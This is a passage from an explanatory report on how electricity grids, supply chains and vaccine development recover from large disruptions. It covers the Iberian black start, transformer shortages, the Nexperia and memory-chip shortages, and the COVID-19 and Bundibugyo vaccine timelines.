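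The Iberian recovery was therefore a fairly favourable case. The rest of the European grid was unharmed and could supply power within minutes, and Iberia's lines and substations were still usable. If a blackout covered most of the continent, many more countries would start in the same position as Portugal.

### A black start, step by step

Operators first have to find out what state the grid is in and divide it into sections. They open switches so that the first generator to start will feed only a short piece of line rather than millions of customers at once. They need measurements from substations that have lost grid power and are running on batteries. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, includes live measurements, status information and voice links among the communications a restoration requires. If a remote connection has failed, somebody has to drive to the substation, perhaps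 through a city without working traffic lights.

Next, a power station has to start on its own. Most cannot, because they need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they produce any. Hydroelectric plants are the usual choice, since a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open the gates and let water turn the turbine. In 2025, attempts to start from local hydroelectric plants failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other parts of Spain, which had to wait for power from neighbouring regions.

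Some plants in the Spanish restoration plan were not available. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports on an inspection of nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. The regulator considered the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the whole process. It told the grid operator to prevent overlapping maintenance shutdowns that could leave too few plants for a restart.

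Once a generator is running, operators connect it to a line that leads to the next power station. An empty line raises the voltage, as it did before the collapse, and a single small generator can absorb only a limited amount of reactive power. If the voltage gets too high, a relay disconnects the line and the operators have to start this step again.

The generator also needs customers, because it cannot run steadily with almost nothing to supply. Operators must connect them in small blocks, as the frequency formula shows. If the restarted plants have a capacity of 200 MW and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, connecting a district that uses 20 MW makes the frequency fall at about 0.6 Hz per second, as fast as losing a tenth of all supply would on a full-sized grid. On a 20,000 MW grid, connecting the same district would make the frequency fall at about 0.006 Hz per second, which nobody would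 notice.

Operators can't easily predict how much power a district will draw. After hours without electricity, refrigerators, pumps and heaters all switch on together, so demand can be far higher than before the blackout. Rooftop solar causes the opposite problem by feeding in power that operators can't see or control. The panel found that this had made the small restarted areas hard to keep stable, and it wants clear rules for reconnecting solar power.

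Once a few stable areas are running, operators can send power to the large stations. Nuclear plants have priority because they need electricity to cool their fuel even after they shut down. A large coal or gas station may take hours to heat up before it can deliver much power. Finally, operators connect the separate areas. The frequency and voltage of two areas must nearly match, and the peaks of their alternating currents must coincide when the switch closes. Otherwise a surge of current can trip the relays and black out both areas.

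Restoring a grid depends on people in different companies talking to each other, and their telephones need electricity. During the 2025 Iberian blackout, the transmission operators' voice systems kept working, but those of distribution companies and power stations failed in places, which slowed the restoration. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for voice and data links that do not depend on public networks. That would have been enough in 2025, but a three-day restoration would outlast it, and every later step would then be slower.

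Fuel is a similar buffer. Backup generators at control rooms and telephone exchanges need diesel, and filling stations cannot pump it without power. Staff get tired, and those at home may be unable to get to work or even receive the call. More intelligence could help plan the order of the steps and quickly diagnose a failed start, but it cannot run a turbine that is in pieces for maintenance. The panel mainly recommends realistic black-start tests and joint training, each at least every three years, which would uncover many of these faults before an emergency.

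### When the equipment is destroyed

A black start brings back a grid whose equipment still works. If an event ruins the equipment, recovery may depend on how long it takes to get replacement large power transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near customers. Manufacturers usually design each one for a particular site. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving it takes special vehicles and a route with strong enough bridges.

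In the second quarter of 2025, average lead times in the United States were 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (nearly three years) for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to surveys by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in Power Magazine. The largest units take longer. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites an estimate of up to four years from the consultancy PwC, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before the boom. Articles published in 2026 still give the figure of 128 weeks, but they are probably repeating the 2025 measurement rather than reporting a new one.

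Demand for transformers has grown much faster than the capacity to manufacture them. Between 2019 and 2025, US demand rose by 274 percent for transformers used at power stations and more than doubled for substation transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Prices have risen by 77 percent since 2019.

Materials are scarce as well. Transformer cores are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which loses little energy when its magnetism reverses. *Power Transformer Lead Times Hit Record Highs* (Garrett, 2026) notes that the United States has only one producer of this steel, Cleveland-Cliffs. Manufacturers are expanding, and *Transformer Shortage Fuels Grid Investment* (Transformers Magazine, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy has put $1.5 billion into transformer production. But new factories take time to build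 and need trained workers.

AI data centres add to the transformer shortage. Each large one needs its own transformers and often new power stations, which need transformers too. ESS News describes data-centre operators and power developers competing for the same limited production slots. A utility that wants a spare has to join the same queue, so the AI boom is slowing one of the grid's slowest repairs, apart from any damage an AI system might do.

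These lead times probably overstate the wait for an urgent replacement if only a few transformers were lost. Factory work has presumably not slowed since 2019, so most of the added delay is time spent in the queue. A government or manufacturer could move a damaged substation to the front, or send it a unit built for a data centre if the voltages matched. Operators can often route power around a single lost transformer anyway, because they plan the grid to survive the failure of any one large component.

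The queue provides no such relief when many transformers fail together. Suppose an event destroys 60, and the utilities have 15 spares that fit. Manufacturers give the other 45 top priority, delivering the first five after a year and five more each month, so the last arrives after 20 months. With 30 spares, the last would arrive only three months sooner, but 15 more places would get a transformer within weeks instead of waiting at least a year.

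US utilities already pool some of their spare transformers, which is cheaper than each company keeping its own. Pooling works well against a local disaster, but if the same event hits every member, they all need the same few transformers. A shortage can also reduce the stock, because a utility that cannot get a new transformer for a growing suburb may be tempted to install a spare.

### Weeks without electricity

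*What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a book from the German parliament's technology assessment office, works out the effects of a hypothetical blackout lasting at least two weeks across several German states, based on how each service depends on electricity. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The consequences of large scale blackouts* calls it the most comprehensive analysis the post's author had found.

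The telephone network fails first. Landlines stop working at once, and most mobile networks are overloaded within minutes or stop when their base stations' short-lived emergency power runs out. Restarting them requires recharging batteries and refilling fuel tanks at thousands of sites. Electric trains stop where they are. Road traffic is chaotic on the first day, then falls sharply because filling stations aren't working. Battery radios become one of the best ways to reach the public.

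Water supplies start to fail within hours of a blackout because most of the network's storage and backup power lasts only a few hours. Districts on high ground lose their supply completely. Germany had 5,200 emergency wells, but people would have to carry the water home. Blocked toilets and poor hygiene raise the risk of disease. People who cook and light their homes with open flames start fires, and the fire service has too little water to put them out.

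Hospitals can run a reduced service on their generators for a while. After 24 hours, nursing homes and dialysis centres have to move some patients out, many of them to hospitals. Pharmacies close, and insulin, blood products and dialysis fluids run short. Petermann and colleagues expect that by the end of the first week at the latest, regional services could no longer cope and very many people would be harmed or die unless help came from outside.

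A blackout disrupts food production, storage and distribution. Farms with thousands of pigs or poultry depend on ventilation, and their emergency generators generally have fuel for about 24 hours. Once ventilation stops, many animals die within hours. Food processing often stops immediately. Big retail warehouses hold large stocks, but most of the food is frozen or chilled, and only a few warehouses can keep it cold for more than two days. Shops then empty within days, partly because customers buy more than usual. The state can release its grain reserve and run large kitchens, but Petermann and colleagues think it very unlikely that this would feed everyone adequately. Without telephones, nobody knows which warehouses still have food or which districts have run out.

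A rough calculation suggests that transporting food takes little fuel. Ten million people who each need 1.5 kilograms of food a day require 15,000 tonnes, or 600 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each. If each lorry drives 200 kilometres and uses 30 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres, they burn 36,000 litres, about the load of one large road tanker. This estimate excludes shorter delivery trips and refrigeration. Even so, getting the fuel out of the tanks and to the right vehicles, and telling the drivers where to go, is a bigger difficulty than the amount of fuel needed.

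The study suggests that authorities and retailers agree on one shop for every 10,000 inhabitants that can operate in a disaster, plus a well-stocked warehouse with generators in each federal state. For the ten million people above, this would mean 1,000 shops, each receiving 15 tonnes a day, less than a full lorry. Hospitals would have priority for fuel and keep larger stocks of medicines. Waterworks, sewage plants and food warehouses could have local power sources that also run when the main grid is down, which many solar installations cannot do.

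The study's claim that it would be "almost impossible" to prevent the collapse of society goes further than its evidence. The study acknowledges many uncertainties about telecommunications, and its scenario leaves almost the whole area dark for the entire period. Real operators would usually get some power stations and lines working and share out the available power. Three hours of electricity a day would let a town refill its water tanks, pump fuel and recharge its telephone network, even though most factories would stay shut. The number of people harmed may therefore depend more on whether a small supply reaches pumps, hospitals and telephone exchanges in the first week than on when the grid is fully restored.

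An outage of many months would disrupt food production as well as distribution. For the first weeks, the task is to distribute food that already exists. Later, farmers need fuel to plant and harvest, electricity for irrigation, and fertiliser from factories that may have no power. A missed planting season can't be made up as soon as power returns, because the next crop still needs months to grow.

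## How shortages travel through supply chains

A factory can lose a supplier as suddenly as a town loses electricity, but the effects usually arrive later because the factory first uses up the parts it has in stock and those already on the way. Meanwhile, its buyers look for another supplier or a substitute part. If they find neither before the stock runs out, the production line stops, and then the factory's own customers begin to use up their stocks.

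### Time to survive and time to recover

David Simchi-Levi, an engineer at MIT, spent three years with the carmaker Ford measuring how exposed it was to such failures. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) uses two measures. The *time to recover* is how long a supplier's site takes to recover. The *time to survive* is how long the customer can keep running without any loss while that site is down, which depends on both stocks and alternative sources.

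If the time to recover is longer, the difference is the time lost:

lost time = time to recover − time to survive

Suppose a car plant has 14 days' stock of a part, no other source for it, and a supplier that needs 100 days to repair its factory. The plant loses 86 days of output, or 68,800 cars if it makes 800 a day. Doubling the stock would save only another 14 days. If engineers could approve a substitute part by day 40, the plant would lose 26 days instead of 86. Running at 10 percent above normal output afterwards, the plant would need 860 days to make up 86 lost days.

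Production can recover at a site other than the damaged one. SCDigest points out that if another factory can make up the lost volume by adding a second shift within a few weeks, the time to recover is those few weeks.

The computer model at Ford simulated shutting down one supplier site at a time for its estimated recovery time and calculated the lost production. It didn't need estimates of how likely a fire or flood was, because the damage depends mostly on how long a site is down and much less on the cause. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could have stopped without reducing Ford's vehicle production, while stopping 408 others would have had a very high impact. Many suppliers had a time to survive (how long production could continue unaffected without them) of less than a week. The potential loss was unrelated to how much Ford spent with a supplier, and some of the worst exposures were cheap, standard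 parts, including a sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention.

The results depend on suppliers' estimates of their own recovery times, which tend to be optimistic. Simchi-Levi and colleagues therefore added the time to survive, which Ford could calculate without those estimates. Ford then only had to question the suppliers whose failure would hurt it quickly. The model also assumes that Ford responds in the best possible way, so real losses would probably be higher.

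*Disruption Risk Mitigation in Supply Chains* (Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2019) describes two further limits of the original approach, which treats recovery times as fixed and lets at most one site fail at a time. The Ford version could handle several failures, but someone had to choose which ones. A software failure like those of 2017 and 2024 could stop hundreds of suppliers at once, and their customers would all turn to the same few backups.

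### A fire and an export ban

On 19 March 2021 a fire damaged a building at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the chips in cars. Outside companies sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help restore the clean room, the dust-free hall where chips are made (Renesas, 2021). Production restarted on 17 April, after 29 days. The last replacement machine arrived on 27 May, and by the end of that month capacity had reached 88 percent of its pre-fire level (Renesas, *UPDATE 9*, 2021). Capacity fully recovered on 24 June, 97 days after the fire (Renesas, *UPDATE 10*, 2021). Less than two weeks after the fire, the chief executive had estimated that recovery would take at least 100 days, according to AutoTechInsight's *Renesas could take about 100 days to reach normal production*.

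The factory lost less than 97 days of output because it recovered in stages. If capacity rose steadily from zero on 17 April to 88 percent at the end of May and then to 100 percent, the loss was equal to about 55 full days. Renesas also moved some production elsewhere. But the fire came during a worldwide chip shortage, when customers had little spare stock. Carmakers had to cancel 11.3 million vehicles in 2021 because of the whole shortage, according to Fortune (2022), but the fire's share is unknown.

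In the second case, government restrictions rather than a fire disrupted supply. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of the company on national security grounds, according to the suppliers' association CLEPA (2025). China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products, according to The American Bazaar. The ban also affected European customers because Nexperia makes chips in Europe, sends them to China for finishing and then ships them back, according to DW.

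Nexperia warned its customers on 9 October that it could no longer guarantee supplies, according to VDA (2025), the German car industry's association. A week later, European carmakers said that stocks would last "only a few weeks" and that approving new suppliers and building up their production would take "several months" (*ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*, European Rubber Journal). Honda was the first carmaker known to run short. It began cutting output in the United States and Canada on 27 October and stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day, 24 days after the export ban (The Japan Times, 2025).

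Other carmakers had more time. Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply* reports that Volkswagen avoided shutdowns by buying from another company. Nissan had enough chips until the first week of November but lacked "a complete view" of its suppliers' suppliers, so that date was uncertain. Nexperia's chips are standard components, and AutoTechInsight's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* describes them as much easier to replace than specialised ones. But a part maker that switches to another chip may need the carmaker's consent, and the two have to agree who is liable if it fails. An AI system could find an equivalent chip in seconds, but getting consent and agreeing on liability would take longer.

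To make the remaining stock last, some companies rationed chips between car models, according to ECG's *Nexperia Crisis* (2025), a briefing from the association of vehicle transport companies. Evertiq (2025) describes a German plan for a neutral third party to run a platform through which companies could coordinate their stocks. Sharing can help even when every company is short. If each of two companies lacks a chip that the other has plenty of, they can trade and finish cars that neither could finish alone.

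The general export ban ended on 7 November, after 34 days, according to De Alba (2025), in *China Removes Nexperia Ban, Relieves EU Trade Strain*. Honda expected to restart the Celaya plant in the week of 21 November, according to LexisNexis' *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling*. The plant had made about 190,000 cars the year before, so a stop of three and a half weeks would have cut output by roughly 13,000. SemiMedia reports that Honda put its losses from chip shortages much higher, at about 110,000 sales in North America and 150 billion yen (about $1 billion) in profit for the financial year. Most of the lost sales must therefore have come from reduced output at other plants. For comparison, Nexperia's revenue from all its customers in 2025 was $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

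The Dutch government gave up control of Nexperia on 19 November, but the company remained split. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that in September 2026 the company's Chinese unit still could not get wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, from the European factories. The Dutch headquarters could not use the Chinese finishing plants, one of which had handled about 70 percent of shipments. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in late 2025 but reached early production with them only in July and August 2026. Replacing an uncooperative partner therefore took longer than rebuilding Renesas's burnt production line.

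### A shortage caused by AI demand

The memory-chip shortage of 2026 came from a *demand shock* rather than a factory fire or a government ban. A demand shock is a sudden, large rise in how much of a product people want to buy. AI data centres need enormous amounts of memory, and their owners can pay more for it than makers of phones and computers. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the market research company IDC that multiyear agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of all memory capacity.

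A shortage of this kind spreads through prices and contracts, so it reaches even buyers whose suppliers are working normally. Buyers without long-term contracts suffer first. EMSNow's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*, an IDC analysis, explains that Apple and Samsung can secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. Companies that sell cheap phones at thin margins have to pass on at least part of the cost, and some of their customers stop buying. As a result, IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

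IDC's forecasts became much worse within a year. *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales* (Thurrott) reports an early forecast from late 2025, and IDC (2026) published another in February. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the phone figures from the December 2026 forecast, and Faisal gives the PC figures.

| IDC forecast | Phones in 2026 | PCs in 2026 | Phones in 2027 | PCs in 2027 |
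|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | −2.9 to −5.2% | −4.9% | not stated | not stated |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | −11.3% | +1.9% | about flat |
| December 2026 | −14% | −13.9% | −12.6% | −11.2% |

Under the December forecast, 953 million phones and 227 million PCs would ship in 2027, and the average phone would cost $682. The forecast drop in phone shipments for 2026 is slightly smaller than the 16.7% in Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, which IDC published in August. It is still about three to five times as large as IDC first expected, so early figures were as poor a guide to the final size of this shortage as they are in an epidemic.

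The shortage is also slow to end because no repair can fix it. Demand has to fall or manufacturers have to build more capacity, which takes years. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC expects no easing until late 2028 and no rebound in PC sales even if the AI boom cools. Higher prices help by encouraging manufacturers to put less memory into each device and customers to keep old devices for longer. Most people can still get a phone, so the effect is milder than in car manufacturing, where lacking one chip stops a plant's production.

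AI demand has begun to affect simpler chips too. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), a Reuters report from November, quotes Nexperia's interim chief executive as saying the company was "totally oversubscribed". Competitors had moved capacity away from the basic chips it sells. A carmaker looking for a substitute would therefore find less spare capacity than a year earlier. Honda's *Fiscal Third Quarter Ended December 31, 2025 Financial Results* (2026) had already named memory as a new supply risk in February, just after reporting progress in preventing a repeat of the Nexperia problem.

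### Over-ordering

Buyers often make a shortage worse by trying to protect themselves from it. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 chips a week and keeps four weeks' stock. Its buyer hears of a possible shortage and decides to double the stock by adding 4,000 chips over the next four weeks. The buyer therefore orders 2,000 chips a week, twice what the factory uses.

The distributor's sales double. If it also keeps four weeks of sales in stock, it now wants 8,000 chips instead of 4,000, so it orders 3,000 a week from the chipmaker. The chipmaker's orders have tripled, although the factory is making no more cars than before. A month later, the factory goes back to ordering 1,000 a week. The distributor now has 4,000 chips too many, so it orders none for four weeks. Swings in orders grow at each step away from the final customer, which is called the *bullwhip effect*.

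Rationing can make over-ordering worse. If the chipmaker can fill only half of every order, a buyer who needs 1,000 chips has a reason to ask for 2,000. If every buyer does this, the chipmaker fills a quarter of each order and everyone still gets 500. But orders now total four times what the factory can make, while real demand is only twice what it can make. A chipmaker that trusts those orders may build a factory that nobody needs. It can reduce the problem by dividing scarce chips according to past purchases or by charging for cancellations.

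ECG's briefing mentions stockpiling during the Nexperia dispute, but nobody seems to have measured how much it added to the shortage. It is also unclear how much of the AI industry's memory demand is precautionary. IDC's estimate of about half counts orders and agreements, which may include memory that data centres will not need for some time. Automated purchasing could make swings in orders larger or smaller. If many companies' AI systems react to the same news within seconds, orders could jump before anyone checks whether the shortage is real. Suppliers can ignore part of that jump if the same systems share figures on what factories actually use.

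### Minimum delays

Even when a supplier has goods ready, shipping them can take weeks. The sea route from Shanghai to Rotterdam through the Suez Canal is about 10,500 nautical miles, which takes a container ship about 27 days at 16 knots, plus time in the ports. Going around Africa, roughly 14,000 nautical miles, takes more than 36 days at the same speed. At 20 knots, the Suez voyage would still take about 22 days, and the ship would burn over 50% more fuel if fuel use per mile rises with the square of speed.

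These delays also work as a buffer. When a factory in Shanghai stops, ships that have already left keep arriving in Rotterdam for almost four weeks, which gives customers there some warning before the shortage begins. But the first delivery after the factory restarts takes just as long to arrive, so the shortage starts later but is no shorter.

Sending small, valuable goods by air can avoid most of the transport delay. If the chips in a car weigh half a kilogram, those for 100,000 cars weigh 50 tonnes, which fits into one large cargo aircraft. Air transport isn't practical for steel or the heaviest transformers, and it doesn't shorten production. A wafer usually spends two to three months going through hundreds of production steps, so a chip factory that restarts with empty machines has little to ship for many weeks.

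### Models of whole economies

A carmaker can study its own suppliers, but a large disruption could pass through thousands of companies that do not know of each other. So some researchers have used records of sales between companies to simulate a whole economy.

In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) used tax records to reconstruct who sold to whom among about 92,000 Hungarian companies. They removed one company at a time and calculated how much its customers and suppliers would have to cut production, then how much those companies' partners would, until the losses stopped spreading. Only 0.035 percent of the companies, about 32, were extremely risky, and the failure of any one of them would affect about 23 percent of national output. Risk depended heavily on a company's position in the network and was not explained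 by its size, much as at Ford, where a shortage of cheap parts could stop production of expensive cars.

The Hungarian model calculates how far the damage would spread but not how quickly. *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains* (Inoue and Todo, 2020) simulates both, using nearly 1.6 million Japanese companies. Each company holds stocks of what it buys and can produce each day only what its scarcest input allows. In the simulation, Tokyo shuts down all production that is not essential to survival. This directly removes 21 percent of Japan's output, but after a month daily output across the country is down by 86 percent because companies elsewhere have run out of supplies or lost their customers. The total loss is 27 trillion yen, or 5.2 percent of annual GDP.

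The shortages of 2021 and 2025 suggest that such models exaggerate the damage. Companies in the models cannot look for new suppliers, as carmakers did in 2025. The models divide scarce goods by a fixed rule, whereas a real supplier can send its last parts to a hospital or to the customer who would lose most. Prices in the models do not rise, so they don't encourage buyers to use less or other producers to make more. These omissions matter more the longer a shortage lasts, because substitution takes time.

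Other simplifications may make the models underestimate damage. The records show how much one company paid another but usually not which product it bought, so the models have to treat companies in the same industry as making similar goods, although a carmaker can't use just any chip. Both networks also contain only domestic companies, so a foreign supplier such as Nexperia would be missing from the Hungarian one. The models are more useful for finding the companies whose failure would spread furthest than for predicting the size of the loss.

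### What larger stocks cost and gain

The simplest way to lengthen the time to survive is to keep more parts, which can be a bargain when the parts are cheap. If the basic chips in a car cost $25 in total, the plant in the first example could cover its 86-day gap with 68,800 extra sets, for $1.72 million. Holding them would cost about $260,000 a year, at 15 percent for interest, storage and ageing. If each car sells for $25,000, a single lost day costs $20 million in sales. The stock would pay for itself even if it were needed only once in several decades.

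Stockpiling makes less sense for bulky or expensive parts. Seats at $1,500 per car would tie up more than $100 million and fill several warehouses, and a design change could make them worthless. Large stocks can also be wasteful. Simchi-Levi told Supply Chain Dive that a time to survive of 60 weeks is "way beyond what companies need". For bulky or expensive parts, it may be cheaper to shorten the time to recover, for example with a second factory that can make the same seat. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota set out to cut recovery times throughout its supply chain to two weeks, according to SCDigest.

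A company that builds up stock in a quiet year gives suppliers a reason to keep some extra capacity, while one that starts after a shortage has begun takes parts from other buyers and adds to the over-ordering. No company could have afforded enough stock to last through the memory shortage, which IDC expects to continue into late 2028. Even a year's supply would mainly have given a phone maker time to redesign its products or sign a better contract.

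## Epidemics and the time needed to make medicines

An epidemic grows exponentially, as the Slammer worm did, but it doubles over days or weeks instead of seconds. Doctors have to find out whether new medicines work before factories can make them and lorries can deliver them. Until the medicines arrive, people have to slow the infection by other means.

### How fast an infection spreads

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The *generation time* is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. If the generation time is the same for everyone, the two give the doubling time:

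doubling time = generation time × ln 2 ÷ ln R

With a generation time of 5 days and an R of 3.2, infections double every 3 days. At an R of 1.4, they double about every 10 days. If R falls below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last.

Growing from 100 infections to a billion takes 23.3 doublings, as many as the invented software fault needed to spread from one device to 10 million. This takes 70 days at 3 days per doubling and about 230 at 10 days, so even the fast epidemic needs far longer than the few days it takes in some fiction. Both figures assume that nothing slows the growth, but people avoid each other when many fall ill, and growing immunity also slows the spread. New infections start to fall once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R, which is 69 percent for an R of 3.2 and 29 percent for an R of 1.4. A billion people are about an eighth of humanity,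 so immunity would hardly delay the faster epidemic on its way to a billion infections but would noticeably delay the slower one.

Air travel largely determines how soon an infection reaches distant countries. Suppose one resident in a thousand flies abroad each day. Among 100 infected people, one leaves about every ten days, but ten doublings later, about 100 infected people leave every day. Many of them feel well because a flight is shorter than most incubation periods, so airport checks miss them. Cancelling 90 percent of flights delays these departures by 3.3 doublings, or 10 days in the fast epidemic and 33 days in the slow one. Once the infection is spreading in the second country, its doubling time affects the number of cases there more than further arrivals do.

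Some epidemics hardly double. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 8,728 confirmed cases by 6 October. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) gives 12,366 by 29 November, with 6,082 deaths. Between those dates there were about 470 new confirmed cases a week, almost the same as in late September. Steady weekly numbers suggest an R close to 1, although confirmed cases also depend on how many people the laboratories can test.

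### The COVID-19 vaccine calendar

The first COVID-19 vaccines are still the benchmark for fast vaccine development. The table shows the timeline for the two leading mRNA vaccines, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and BioNTech.

| Date | Days since the sequence | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | 0 | The full genome sequence of the virus is public |
| 13 January | 2 | Moderna and US government scientists settle their design |
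| 16 March | 65 | First trial dose (Moderna) |
| 27 July | 198 | Both vaccines enter large efficacy trials |
| 9 November | 303 | First efficacy result (Pfizer–BioNTech) |
| 2 December | 326 | The United Kingdom authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 8 December | 332 | First dose outside a trial |

The 326 days to authorisation match the figure in *100 day mission*, from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Design took two of those days, but only because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. Making and checking the first trial batch took 63 days. Early trials and preparation for the large ones took 133 days, the wait for an efficacy result took 105, and the final analysis and official review took 23.

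A vaccine efficacy trial is slow because researchers have to wait for enough participants to fall ill to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. The Pfizer–BioNTech trial gave two doses three weeks apart, and its main result counted only illnesses that began at least a week after the second dose, four weeks after the first. After that, a trial's speed depends on how often participants fall ill. If a trial needs 150 cases and has 30,000 participants, of whom one in 10,000 falls ill each day, it collects three cases a day and takes 50 days. If public health measures cut the illness rate to a tenth, the same trial takes 500 days, or needs ten times as many participants to finish in 50.

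Companies shortened the wait for COVID-19 vaccines by starting production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This risked money but not the health of trial participants. After a factory has made the active ingredient, another plant has to fill it into vials, and inspectors have to check each batch. If a filling line produces 480,000 ten-dose vials a day, 20 lines would need about 167 days to fill two doses for each of 8 billion people. Distribution then requires freezers (the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine at first required about −70°C) and people to give the injections. A million vaccinators each giving 100 injections a day would need 160 days.

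Many countries waited much longer for vaccines. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year, based on officially reported deaths. But supply fell short, and by the end of 2021, almost two years after the virus's genome sequence was published, more than 90 countries had not reached WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of their people.

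### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed cutting the time needed to develop a vaccine against a new virus to 100 days, less than a third of the time it took for COVID-19. The G7 and G20 governments support this *100 Days Mission*, which now includes tests and treatments. Its goals for day 100 are an accurate rapid test approved for bedside use, a first treatment with emergency authorisation, and a vaccine with emergency authorisation that is ready for production at scale. Mass vaccination would therefore come after day 100.

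The 100 Days Mission moves as much work as possible to the years before an outbreak. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* lists three requirements: vaccine technology that already covers the most dangerous groups of viruses, agreed plans for manufacturing and regulation, and teams that are ready to respond. If scientists have already tested a vaccine against one member of a virus family, they can adapt it to a related virus and reuse much of what they know about its safety and production.

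Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what such a vaccine would have changed. Their model sorted people into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups, and included vaccination and hospital care. For each of 180 countries and territories, excluding China, they adjusted R over time until the model reproduced the estimated excess deaths. They then reran the model with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than in reality, but kept each country's rollout the same.

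| Scenario | Deaths prevented by the end of 2021 | Fewer days of restrictions per country |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier vaccine, same restrictions | 8.33 million | 0 |
| Earlier vaccine, more manufacturing and better health systems, same restrictions | 11.01 million | 0 |
| Earlier vaccine, restrictions end soon after vaccination targets are met | 5.76 million | 70 |
| Earlier vaccine, more manufacturing and better health systems, restrictions end soon after targets are met | 9.20 million | 133 |

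The first figure equals 57 percent of all excess deaths in the period. It includes 4.80 million deaths in lower-middle-income countries, because many of these countries received vaccines only after the large wave of 2021. High-income countries account for only 1.33 million, since their actual vaccination campaigns had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could prevent.

CEPI paid for the study, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. The study's most generous assumption is that an earlier rollout would have been otherwise unchanged. In 2020 manufacturers used those 232 days to prepare production, so a campaign that began in April would have had far fewer doses unless the factories already existed. The estimate of 8.33 million is therefore probably too high for faster development alone. It could also be wrong in either direction because earlier vaccination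 might have changed how people behaved and which variants evolved.

The *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (IPPS, 2026), from the secretariat that tracks the mission, concluded in January that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it follows had moved to a later trial phase since its previous review. Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 had fallen by 29 percent in 2024, and in August 2025 a US agency ended 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. But in September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced that Norway and the United Kingdom had pledged up to $240 million between them for its work from 2027 to 2031.

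### The Bundibugyo outbreak as a test

The mission's 100 days began on 17 May 2026, when WHO declared the Bundibugyo outbreak an international emergency. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, by Lurie and Kelland (2026) of CEPI, describes a fast start. CEPI funded three vaccine projects within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of a University of Oxford candidate. The first volunteers received an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016.

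On day 100, however, there was no approved vaccine or treatment and no rapid bedside test, according to IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast*. The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial in the DRC only on 30 November, day 197. The COVID-19 vaccines had reached that stage 198 days after the virus's sequence was published. The comparison is rough, because the two counts start from different events and COVID-19 research had far more money, but six years of preparation had not visibly shortened the time needed to reach an efficacy trial.

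Production did not delay the trial. According to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), the Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses. The trial began in October, more than four months after the emergency declaration, even though it started with Ervebo, which needed no design work. Ervebo is licensed against the related Zaire virus and may also protect against Bundibugyo.

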